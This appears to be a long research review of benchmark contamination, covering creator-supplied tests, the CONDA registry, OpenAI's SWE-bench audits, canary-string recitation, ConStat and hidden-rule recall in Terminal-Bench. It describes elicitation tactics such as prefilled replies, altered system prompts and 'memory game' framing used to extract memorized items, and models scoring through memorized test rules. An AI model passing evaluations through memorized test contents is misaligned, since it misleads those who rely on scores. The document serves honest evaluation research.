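Reuel and colleagues ask creators to release their scoring code because small differences between implementations can change a model's measured performance. The same reasoning applies to contamination tests. If one tester uses a strict match rule and another a loose one, a difference in leak rates between two models may come entirely from the rules.

However, a shared test removes only the differences between testers. Models may still respond differently to the same prompt. For example, two commercial models refused the KMMMU completion test nearly every time. A fair comparison requires a test that works about equally well on each model, and creators cannot guarantee that for models that do not exist yet.

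Reserving control items takes little work while a benchmark is being built and much more later. For MMLU, Braun notes, someone would have to commission a new matched set for each subject. The creators only have to design the test once, but somebody has to run it on every new model because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark certified clean today may be contaminated by the next web crawl. The creators may also have to replace control items that have leaked.

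Creator-supplied tests also shift work from testers to creators, who may have few resources. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) addresses the same objection to requiring evaluators to publish detailed data for each benchmark item. It proposes shared infrastructure, with a common archive, a standard format and converters for widely used evaluation software. A similar system for contamination tests would let creators supply a canary, control items and a threshold without writing all the code themselves.

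### Who recommends it

Reuel and colleagues developed the BetterBench criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They scored benchmarks only on matters that creators control and that the team and its interviewees agreed on. One criterion is whether a benchmark includes a training_on_test_set task like the one in BIG-bench.

A benchmark gets 0 points if it has no contamination test and 5 if its creators mention the risk but offer no way to check. It gets 10 for a test that covers only part of the data and 15 for a comprehensive one. The scoring rule does not mention false positives or control items, so a benchmark could get full marks for a test whose error rate nobody has measured.

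In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that creators "implement tests to detect data contamination and apply them to the benchmark", keep a held-out set of items, and investigate whether the source material appears in common training data. Their reason is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. A correct answer is not evidence that a model can reason if the model is repeating it from memory.

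Checking benchmark items at creation shows whether existing models may have seen them, which is most useful when the data is already public or a language model wrote it. Including the checks in the benchmark lets people test later models too. Bean and colleagues recommend both, but do not specify a prompt or a threshold. When they apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they recommend only a canary string and held-out items.

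### How far creators comply

Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks, which averaged 6.2 out of 15 for implementation, the lowest average of the four stages they scored. The 16 benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose models) averaged 5.5, and the other eight averaged 7.5. These averages also cover other criteria, such as whether the scoring code is available, so they do not show how many benchmarks included a contamination test. The BetterBench website breaks down each benchmark's score by criterion.

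Other findings suggest that compliance was low. Reuel and colleagues report that only a few of the benchmarks used unique identifiers or encryption, citing BIG-bench and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as examples. They also found that 17 of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results. Creators who have not released one seem unlikely to have released a well-calibrated contamination test. In Bean and colleagues' much larger sample, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so supplying a test with a known false positive rate would be a big step for most creators.

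Both reviews cover benchmarks from 2024 or earlier. Among newer benchmarks, AgentFairBench comes closest to the proposal, while SGAnalog and KMMMU follow parts of it. These examples show that creators can carry out at least part of the proposal, but not how many do.

### Creators' interest in a clean result

Creators benefit when people use and cite their benchmark, and evidence of contamination may drive users away. Creators therefore have a reason to choose a weak test. A match rule that almost no completion can satisfy would make the benchmark look clean, and the creators could truthfully advertise a very low false positive rate.

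People can also judge their own work generously without bad intent. When Reuel and colleagues filled in their own checklist for BetterBench, they answered "yes" to whether it had a build status (an automatic indicator of whether the code runs), and explained that they would include one when they released the code. Under their scoring rules, a benchmark whose creators mention the need for working code but do nothing meaningful about it gets 5 points out of 15.

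One reply to this objection is that anyone can rerun a public procedure, which is a good safeguard against false reporting. If a creator reports a leak rate of 2% and outside testers get 30% with the same model and prompts, the discrepancy will be obvious. But if the test is too weak to detect a leak, outside testers who rerun it will miss the leak too.

Creators should also show that their test detects contamination in a model known to have it. Ishida and colleagues did this for randomised answers, and Cheng and colleagues for trap items, by training models on the altered benchmarks. Outsiders can run a similar check themselves by training a small open model on the public items and seeing whether the official test flags it. If it does not, the test is probably too weak to support a claim that other models are clean.

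Creators sometimes publish bad news about their own benchmarks. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, and later reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that models had trained on solutions and that many of the benchmark's automatic checks were faulty. It audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that the checks rejected correct solutions for at least 59.4% of those audited, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. This is only modest evidence that creators will be candid, because OpenAI also develops models and may have less to lose from a benchmark's decline than an academic team would.

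Outside testers also have interests in the result. Researchers who invent a detection method have reason to hope it finds contamination, while model developers have reason to hope it does not. Creators' conflict of interest therefore justifies checking their tests, but not leaving the testing entirely to others.

### Preventing contamination instead

Under other proposals, creators would keep their items out of training data. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, recommend that creators encrypt public test data and release it under a licence that forbids distributing modified versions. A password-protected zip file is enough to stop a web crawler that collects plain text from reading the data, and the creator publishes the password alongside it so that anyone can still use the benchmark.

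Jacovi and colleagues also advise creators to avoid items whose solutions are already online. For closed models, they tell creators to refuse to evaluate them unless the provider offers a way to keep the test data out of training. They assume that everyone values clean test data and will cooperate. Encryption does not stop a developer who deliberately decrypts the file and trains on it, and a single user who posts the decrypted items can undo the protection. For this reason, *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* also warns against publishing papers with prompts that contain test data.

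*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious method that would avoid publishing most of the questions as text. It relies on how Transformers, the design behind most current language models, work. Training on a text requires all of its tokens, but continuing it requires only the intermediate results the model stored while reading (the key-value cache) and one more internal state for the last token. The creator would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model, then publish these stored results with the answer in plain text. Evaluators would translate the stored results into a form their own model could use and let it generate a reply.

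The proposal requires that recovering the questions be impractical, that models answer about as well as they would from the original text, and that the data work with different models. None of these is certain. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from the cache, though these work much less well on many newer designs. They also acknowledge that the method works only for Transformers and is a poor fit for many agent tasks and conversations. Storage is a smaller problem, since they estimate that a compressed version of MMLU would take about 3.7 gigabytes.

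The translation step could also make scores harder to compare. Translation tends to work better between models with similar designs, so a model unlike the anchor might score lower because it received a worse copy of the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest calibrating the results and comparing scores on the original and encoded versions of existing benchmarks. Until someone shows that the translation losses are small and similar across models, the method could replace one source of unfairness with another.

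Encryption has no such effect on scores, and it works well alongside a creator-supplied test. The encrypted file can contain a canary and randomly ordered items, and anyone with the key can run the test. If someone reposts the decrypted file, encryption cannot reveal the leak, but the test may later detect a model that trained on the copy. Contamination-resistant data would make outsiders more dependent on the creators, because without reading the questions they could not write completion prompts for them or search training data for copies.

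## What happens when others test a benchmark after its release?

Many widely used benchmarks came out without a contamination test, so others had to devise ways to check later whether models had seen them. Testers have searched training data, asked models to recite items or canary strings, and compared scores on old and new items. They have found a good deal of contamination, including in one of the industry's standard coding benchmarks.

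### A registry of contamination cases

In 2023, Sainz and colleagues called for a public registry that would list contaminated models and benchmarks with the evidence. They worried more about research papers drawing wrong conclusions from contaminated results than about leaderboards. One of their examples was CoNLL-2003, a dataset for finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. ChatGPT could reproduce parts of it, yet several preprints had used it to evaluate ChatGPT. Sainz and colleagues wanted peer reviewers to look for such problems and conferences to flag published papers that had them.

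They also proposed a way to measure contamination in models whose training data is secret. The tester shows the model several consecutive items from the dataset and checks whether it generates the next one. The degree of contamination is the number of items the model reproduces divided by the total. If the model produces something similar but not identical, a person has to decide whether it counts.

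A workshop on data contamination, CONDA, set up a registry in 2024. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, describe how it worked. Contributors submitted entries on GitHub, where others could discuss them before the organisers accepted them. Each entry named a training corpus or a model, an evaluation dataset, the estimated percentage of contaminated items and the evidence. By late June 2024, 23 contributors had submitted 566 entries, which covered 91 datasets and 42 corpora and models. The report counts 432 cases of contamination and 144 negative results. (These add up to 576, so at least one of the figures is slightly off.)

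The negative results are useful because a researcher choosing a model for an experiment needs to know which models appear uncontaminated. Some datasets have entries showing contamination in one model and none in another.

The organisers warn that the evidence is "hardly comparable". Some contributors searched training data for a shared run of 13 words, others searched for 50 matching characters or the whole item, and others prompted a model instead. The report also counts any result above 0% as a case of contamination, so a dataset with one leaked item adds as much to the total as one that leaked completely.

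Much of the evidence about closed models probably came from their developers. The organisers list the technical reports on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM among their sources, and only the developers could search those models' training data. GPT-3 has 24 contaminated test sets in the registry, more than any other model, but that may only be because OpenAI documented its contamination more thoroughly than other companies did.

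In August 2024, the organisers said the registry was still online and open to contributions, and that they expected to add newer models. The newest model in their report is Claude 3 Opus, so the published findings don't cover any of today's leading models.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The best-known retrospective test is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Each problem in this benchmark gives the model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model has to write a fix that passes a set of tests it cannot see. OpenAI curated the benchmark itself by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, SWE-bench, and released the best 500 in August 2024. The audit counts as retrospective, even though one of the benchmark's creators ran it, because it came 18 months later and used a method that nobody had specified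 at release.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, because their hidden tests required details missing from the bug reports. One problem, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called edit_only. GPT-5.2's reasoning described this parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django had added it in version 4.1.

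OpenAI then built an automated test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the problem's ID, the bug report, the reference solution and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns and could adapt its strategy to the answers by varying its questions, changing the system prompt or writing the opening words of the other model's reply.

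After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the problem had been revealed and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked every strong case to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples it published.

With 500 problems and 15 turns each, this allowed up to 7,500 questions per model, far more than a person could improvise. Giving GPT-5 the solution lets it detect when a model's answers are close to it and press for more. But it also makes it easy for GPT-5 to give hints, so the results depend heavily on the second judge, whose error rate OpenAI does not report.

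The most convincing example is from Gemini 3 Flash, because GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID. The bug was in Django's rule for valid usernames. The rule ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Gemini described the bug in nearly the original words and wrote out the fix, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z` in two places and giving the correct line numbers. It could hardly have worked this out from an ID that contains only the project's name and a number.

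The other two published examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 had a hint that a function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and it gave a fix that returned early if the username or the password was missing. The hint already covers the username check, and a good programmer might have added the password check. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix that OpenAI prints only deletes those lines. They were already in Astropy's public code, so the model could have learned them without seeing the fix.

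OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. It gives no leak rates, so readers cannot tell whether a model recalled five problems or 300, or whether one model recalled many more than another. The audit gives readers good reason to distrust the scores but no way to correct them. Comparing the three models would be difficult even with leak rates, because GPT-5 had a different conversation with each. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models probably differ in capability.

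OpenAI also ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, which serves as a rough control. It found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word. If GPT-5's hints had caused most of the strong cases, the results should have been similar on both benchmarks. The comparison would be much more useful if it included numbers.

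OpenAI published evidence against its own model as well as the other two developers' models, and said that it had first found the problem in its own. Its findings could otherwise have looked self-serving, because the other two developers are its competitors.

### Did exposure raise the scores?

OpenAI says that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because their training had included details that the hidden tests required and the bug report left out. It does not say how much more likely. If this explanation is right, faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A test that requires a name missing from the bug report rejects correct solutions from models that had not seen the problem, while a contaminated model may reproduce the name and pass.

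*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) independently supports part of this explanation. Ding wrote a program that checks whether a coding benchmark's tests depend on names, file paths or exact messages that the task description does not mention. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of the 98 graded tasks had a test that required a name or path that an agent could not infer. Parts of the code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

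A name that a problem requires but doesn't state works a little like an accidental canary string, because a model that has never seen the original project is unlikely to produce it. It is much less reliable than an actual canary string, though, because a model might guess a conventional name such as get_annotation, which one SWE-bench Verified problem requires.

Ding also found that the affected tests shift scores on individual projects and favour agents that reproduce the original names. Removing these tests, however, left SWE-Milestone's ranking largely unchanged. Hidden requirements can therefore distort scores without changing which model comes first. Without leak rates, we cannot tell whether the same was true of SWE-bench Verified.

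### The move to SWE-bench Pro, and away from it

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were available. It also asked benchmark creators to put their data behind passwords and developers to strictly filter out canary strings. Both steps have to happen before a model trains on the data.

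OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a second audit, this time of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but the true figure could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 445 as closely.

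Faulty tasks, not contamination, caused the reversal. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, some were so lax that incomplete solutions passed, and some task descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. By the agents' count, about 23% of the tasks had a fault other than lax tests. If a model could never pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leading models must therefore have passed some of the tasks counted as faulty. They may have guessed well or remembered the original code, or the audit may have been too harsh on some tasks.

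According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis has also replaced SWE-bench Pro in its indices, with a benchmark called DeepSWE. Each such change makes it harder to compare models over time. If a developer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, SWE-bench Pro in early 2026 and DeepSWE later that year, nobody could compare the three scores without retesting the older models.

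In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) uses the same history to argue for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", including checks for leaks. During the 18 months before OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, companies used its scores to promote new models, and customers used scores of this kind to choose tools. Publishing a leak rate with each model might have raised doubts sooner.

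### Asking models for a canary string

Some retrospective tests are much more casual. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it for BIG-bench's canary string, a random identifier in the benchmark's files that a model could not guess. Forum users obtained the string from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and later from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Testers used different prompts. The user who tested Llama 3.1 405B first asked what a canary string was, then asked whether the model knew BIG-bench's, and finally asked it to try to provide the string. The model said in its second reply that it had no specific knowledge of the string, but gave it correctly in its third. A tester who stopped after two questions would have recorded a negative result. The user had started on Meta's own chat site but had to switch to another site because the model on Meta's had looked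 the string up on the web.

Such prompts can be fragile. When the user wrote "BIG-BENCH" in capitals, GPT-4o-mini seemed not to recognise the benchmark and made up a string. With the correct spelling, "BIG-bench", it usually recognised the name. The user had tried the wrong spelling only about six times, so even this observation is tentative. If benchmark creators supplied the exact prompt, testers would at least avoid this kind of error.

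People also disagree about what a positive result means, since a model could have learned the string from a blog post or from another benchmark that reuses it. One user acknowledged this but argued that the result is still informative, because the easiest way to exclude benchmark data is to drop every document that contains the string, and a model trained without those documents would not have learned it.

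This argument was correct for Google. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini's training data confirmed that Google does not filter by canary strings. It looks for and removes text that includes benchmark questions, whether or not the text contains a canary. This person considered Google's method stronger than a canary filter but would have preferred to use both. They made no claim about other companies' models.

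A critic replied that Google's method, searching for known questions, is weaker than a canary filter. The filter removes benchmarks that the developer has never heard of, along with discussions and model transcripts that people marked with the canary string so that developers would exclude them. The search can miss all of these, but it can find a question that someone has copied into a forum post without the canary, which the filter would miss. Using both methods is therefore sensible.

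Anthropic's case is harder to explain because its public statements often suggest that it filters out documents containing canary strings, yet Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string. The filter may have missed some documents, or it may have worked differently from what outsiders assumed.

Recitation of the canary is therefore good evidence about how a developer filters its data and weak evidence about any particular score.

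### Comparing scores instead of eliciting text

Testers can avoid having to interpret recitation by measuring how contamination affects scores. If a model does much better on a benchmark than on similar questions it has not seen, its score is probably inflated, whether or not it can recite any of the benchmark.

The main difficulty is that the new questions may be harder than the originals, which was Braun's objection to comparing GSM8K with GSM1k. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) address this in *ConStat* by testing a group of other models on both sets. Harder questions should lower every model's score, while contamination should raise only the contaminated models' scores on the original questions.

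The method works by matching ranks. Suppose that a model's score on the new questions would place it eighth from the bottom among 20 reference models. Its expected score on the original benchmark is then whatever the eighth-lowest reference model scored there. To get a prediction for scores that fall between two reference models, Dekoninck and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the matched pairs. If H is this curve, the estimated inflation is

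δ = (score on the original benchmark) − H(score on the new questions).

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new questions. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder. The model actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 percentage points. To calculate a p-value, they repeat the estimate many times, randomly resampling both the questions and the reference models. They resample the models because a different choice of reference models would have produced a somewhat different curve.

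Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by this effect, so a model that saw every item but gained nothing from it counts as clean. But a model can count as contaminated without having seen any items, if its developer chose its settings to maximise the benchmark score. This departs from the usual definition, but it fits the concern about comparability, because a buyer comparing two models cares more about whether the scores are inflated than about how that happened.

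The choice of new questions determines what kind of inflation the test can find. Rephrased versions of the original items reveal a model that has memorized the exact wording. New items of the same kind reveal a model that has learned the original problems well enough to answer reworded versions. A different benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K, can reveal a model that has adapted to the style of one benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this last kind of inflation the least serious, since real differences between two benchmarks can also produce a gap in scores.

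To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated two small models in many ways and kept 61 of the resulting versions. ConStat detected 89% of the cases in which a model had memorized the exact wording and 98% of those in which it knew the particular problems. The best competing methods, which look for signs that items were in the training data, detected 85% and 71%. Most of the competing methods had an unrealistic advantage, because their thresholds were set with items known to be clean. The researchers then applied ConStat to public models and found substantially inflated scores for several, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and the three models at the top of a popular leaderboard for open models.

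ConStat measures inflation only relative to other models. If a leak had raised all the reference models' scores by ten points, a model with the same ten-point gain would appear uncontaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this because contaminated reference models make false accusations less likely. This limitation does little harm to a ranking, because models with equal inflation stay in the same order. It matters more for a claim such as "this model solves 90% of school mathematics problems", which could be wrong for every model. Dekoninck and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to write the new questions, which carries some risk because models trained on its output might find them unusually easy.

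Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published a more recent test of this kind, MaxxBench, in October 2026. It is based on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, which should limit contamination. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 of the tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. A model that understands the original task should handle such a change.

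*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The replication used four attempts per original task and two per modified task, so each drop has a standard error of roughly four points if the attempts are independent. Both drops are therefore probably too large to be due to chance.

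The two drops differ by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about six, so the replication provides no evidence that Kimi's score was more inflated than DeepSeek's. The modified tasks may also be harder, since an extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. If that were the whole explanation, one would expect a similar drop in both models. Running more models and applying ConStat's correction would help, especially if some of the models were older than DeepSWE.

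Even a clear result would not establish the cause. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets the drops as a sign that developers may have tuned their models to tasks like DeepSWE's, which they could do without training on the test items. It considers a model's knowledge of hidden test rules better evidence of a leak, and examines such knowledge on another benchmark.

### Advantages over a test fixed at release

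Retrospective testing can cover benchmarks whose creators did nothing to prepare for it. The CONDA registry includes MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, none of which has a canary, and ConStat produced results for all three. Researchers will keep citing scores on such benchmarks for years, and improving how new benchmarks are released won't help with those scores.

Testing after release can also detect answers that a model learned from sources other than the benchmark's files. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects such as Django, so a developer who trains a model on Django's code will include some of them without downloading the benchmark. Neither a canary nor a shuffled order would have revealed this. GPT-5 could find these leaks because its questions were about the fixes themselves.

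Someone testing a benchmark after its release can follow up unexpected clues. OpenAI started looking because the reasoning of one of its models mentioned a parameter that should not have been available to it. No creator in 2023 could have written a test for that, since models did not yet produce long reasoning that a tester could read. A fixed prompt also fails when a model refuses to answer it, as two commercial models did in the KMMMU test. As a tester, GPT-5 could try another approach, and in one case it presented its questions to GPT-5.2 as a memory game.

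Finally, an outside tester has no benchmark of its own to defend. Dekoninck and colleagues had nothing to lose if GSM8K turned out to be compromised, although they did have a new method to promote. The better safeguard is that others can test the same benchmark again. Another team replicated the MaxxBench comparison within weeks of its publication, using its own setup, and also found large drops. It could do so because Lo and Lo had fixed the modified tasks and the scoring rules, as a benchmark's creator would when supplying a test.

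## Can results from different contamination tests be compared?

Two people can test the same model on the same benchmark, make no mistakes and still report leak rates that differ tenfold. A leak rate depends on how much of the benchmark the model has memorized and how often it refuses to answer, but also on how the tester words the prompt, how many times they send it, what they count as a match and who judges the replies.

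### How repeated attempts change a leak rate

Suppose that a prompt recovers a leaked item 5% of the time. A tester who tries each item once will find about 5% of the leaked items. If another tester tries 15 times and counts an item as leaked after any success, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

Errors build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly sees a recitation in 1% of replies, a tester who makes 15 attempts per item will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, of clean items. Suppose a model has memorized 100 of a benchmark's 500 items. With one attempt per item, the tester flags about five memorized items and four clean ones, for a leak rate of 1.8%. With 15 attempts, the tester flags about 54 memorized items and 56 clean ones. The leak rate is now 22%, close to the true 20%, even though more than half of the flagged items are clean.

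A second judge who checks every positive can greatly reduce false positives. If the two judges make mistakes independently, 15 attempts will wrongly flag only about 0.15% of clean items. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, 15 attempts will wrongly flag about 7%. Two copies of the same language model reading the same reply probably share many of their mistakes.

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent and that every memorized item is equally easy to recover. Real tests often break both assumptions. With greedy decoding, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so repeating the prompt reveals almost nothing new. Some items are also easier to recover than others. If a model always recites the same 5% of items and never the others, its leak rate stays at 5% regardless of the number of attempts. If half of the items have a 10% chance of recovery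 and the rest have none, the leak rate rises from 5% to about 40% over 15 attempts.

The number of attempts can change which model looks more contaminated. Suppose model A always recites the same 10% of a benchmark, while model B has a 5% chance of reciting any given item on each attempt. After one attempt per item, A's leak rate is twice B's. After 15 attempts, B's leak rate has risen to about 54%, while A's is still 10%.

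Testers can make such results more comparable by publishing the outcome of every attempt. If an item leaked in c of n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If an item leaked in three of 15 attempts, a tester with five attempts would have detected the leak with probability 1 − 792/3,003, or about 74%. The average of this probability over all items estimates the leak rate that the tester would have reported.

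The correction does not work for adaptive tests, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 adapted its questions to the replies. The chance of success and the risk of giving the answer away probably both rise as the questioner learns what works.

Changing the match rule can also reverse the order of two models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on HumanEval+, which contains the HumanEval problems with more tests, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 98.8% of the questions and MiMo-V2.5-Base, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reproduced 72.0%. When the rule also required the reference solution, the figures were 6.1% and 7.9%, so MiMo appeared slightly more contaminated. One likely reason for the steep fall is that reference solutions can differ between versions of a dataset, so a model that recites HumanEval's solution can fail the stricter rule on HumanEval+.

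### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on the command line and hidden tests check the results. If an agent states a rule that appears only in those tests, it may have seen them during training.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for such statements in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, published in November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises their findings: Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task file contradicted one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule. This is strong evidence of recall, because a model that had only guessed a sensible rule would probably follow the written instruction instead.

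*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a replication on version 4.0 of the benchmark, with two ways of looking for hidden rules. In normal solving, the model worked on the task, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that neither the instructions nor the tool output had mentioned. In the listing test, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had received, and the judge checked the list. Each model had one attempt per task. The table shows how many tasks produced at least one candidate, a statement that the judge matched to a hidden rule.

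| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal solving | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 tasks (1.6%) |
| Listing instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 tasks (9.1%) |

K3.1 Pro has the higher rate in both rows, and even the smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). The size of the gap is much less certain. K3.1 Pro's rate is nine times K3's in normal solving but less than six times K3's in the listing test.

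The comparison would have been far less reliable if a different tester had assessed each model using a different method. Watching K3.1 Pro solve tasks and asking K3 to list its instructions would have given 14.3% for K3.1 Pro and 9.1% for K3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Swapping the methods would have given 51.5% and 1.6%, making K3.1 Pro look more than 30 times worse.

Schaeffer and Räuker's original 23.3% is a share of attempts, while the replication reported a share of tasks. With four attempts per task, for example, 23.3% of attempts could mean that the model stated hidden rules every time on 23.3% of the tasks, or once each on as many as 93% of them. The replication made only one attempt per task, so its share of tasks is also its share of attempts. If the 23.3% also comes from normal solving, the fair comparison is with the replication's 14.3%. The two results may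 not conflict, since nine candidates in 63 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 25%.

The judge's error rate is unknown, which matters most when the counts are small. If the judge wrongly found a candidate in 1% of transcripts, there would be a 47% chance of at least one false candidate in 63 tasks, so K3's single case could be a mistake. K3's six candidates in the listing test are harder to explain as judge errors, but some of them, and some of K3.1 Pro's 34, may be lucky guesses. A list of instructions contains many statements, and a sensible guess may happen to match a hidden rule.

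One published example shows how hard it can be to tell recall from a good guess. The task was to write a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges specified. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so a model might come close from music theory alone. A task about measuring radioactivity in food provides stronger evidence of recall. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction but left it out, despite a concern about the physics, on the grounds that its instructions prohibited it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the resulting value fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

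These two models are also unusually easy to compare. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which means the Chinese company Moonshot made it by training K3 further. The difference therefore probably arose during that further training. The training data may have included the hidden tests, or K3.1 Pro may have become more likely to write down rules that K3 had also learned. The contradicted task files suggest that a change in how the model writes does not explain all of the difference.

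### When the assumptions behind a test fail

Methods for detecting contamination rely on different assumptions about the signs that exposure leaves in a model. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 50 papers and identifies eight such assumptions. Examples are that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has seen, that it can recite such text, and that its replies vary less when it has seen the question. From their own experiments and earlier work, Fu and colleagues conclude that six of the eight can fail. They did not test the other two, which depend on very specific conditions.

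Their experiments tested three assumptions on models whose training data is known. They took up to 1,000 items from the training portion of a dataset and up to 1,000 from a portion the model had not seen, then checked whether each method could tell them apart. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a seen item a more suspicious score than an unseen one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

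Every method scored close to 50% on data from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text. The models had seen this data only once or twice, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks that appear many times in training data. It is consistent with Oren and colleagues' finding that their order test missed test sets that appeared once.

Results varied much more for data used in fine-tuning. On one medical dataset, a test based on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) had an AUC of 99.4%. A test that counted how many tokens were among the model's 25 most likely guesses scored 48.9% on the same model and dataset. The perplexity test scored only 62.5% when it used the first 50 tokens of each item instead of the first 200. Fu and colleagues explain that the opening tokens served as the prompt during fine-tuning, and the model did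 not learn to reproduce them.

A perplexity test can also look accurate when it is mostly measuring how predictable the text is. Fu and colleagues found that the test appeared to work well when the seen items came from an easily predicted kind of text and the unseen items from a harder kind, but did badly when they reversed the kinds of text.

This problem complicates the impressive results of CoDeC, a newer method from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026). The method measures how well a model predicts an item on its own, then how well it predicts the same item when another from the same dataset is placed before it. The added item usually helps a model that has not seen the dataset, because it shows the style and format. A model trained on the dataset gains little and may do worse, because the extra text disrupts what it has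 memorized. The contamination score is the share of items that the model predicts less well with the added item than without it.

CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods. But the unseen datasets were newer than the models and included recent benchmarks and news, while the seen ones were parts of large training collections, so the two groups differed in more than whether the models had seen them. Zawalski and colleagues partly addressed this concern by fine-tuning models on various datasets, both seen and unseen, which raised the CoDeC score above 90% every time.

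The two studies also show why AUCs from different papers shouldn't be compared directly. Both tested Pythia, a family of open models, with methods based on how well the model predicts a text. Fu and colleagues got an AUC of about 50% when telling apart items within the same kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues got about 77%, but they were telling apart whole datasets, which is easier when the datasets differ in style.

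A high CoDeC score also does not prove that a benchmark was in the training data. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU got high CoDeC scores even on MMLU questions it had not seen. Someone who needs a list of leaked items would call this a false positive, but it is a correct result for someone worried about a model adapting too closely to one benchmark.

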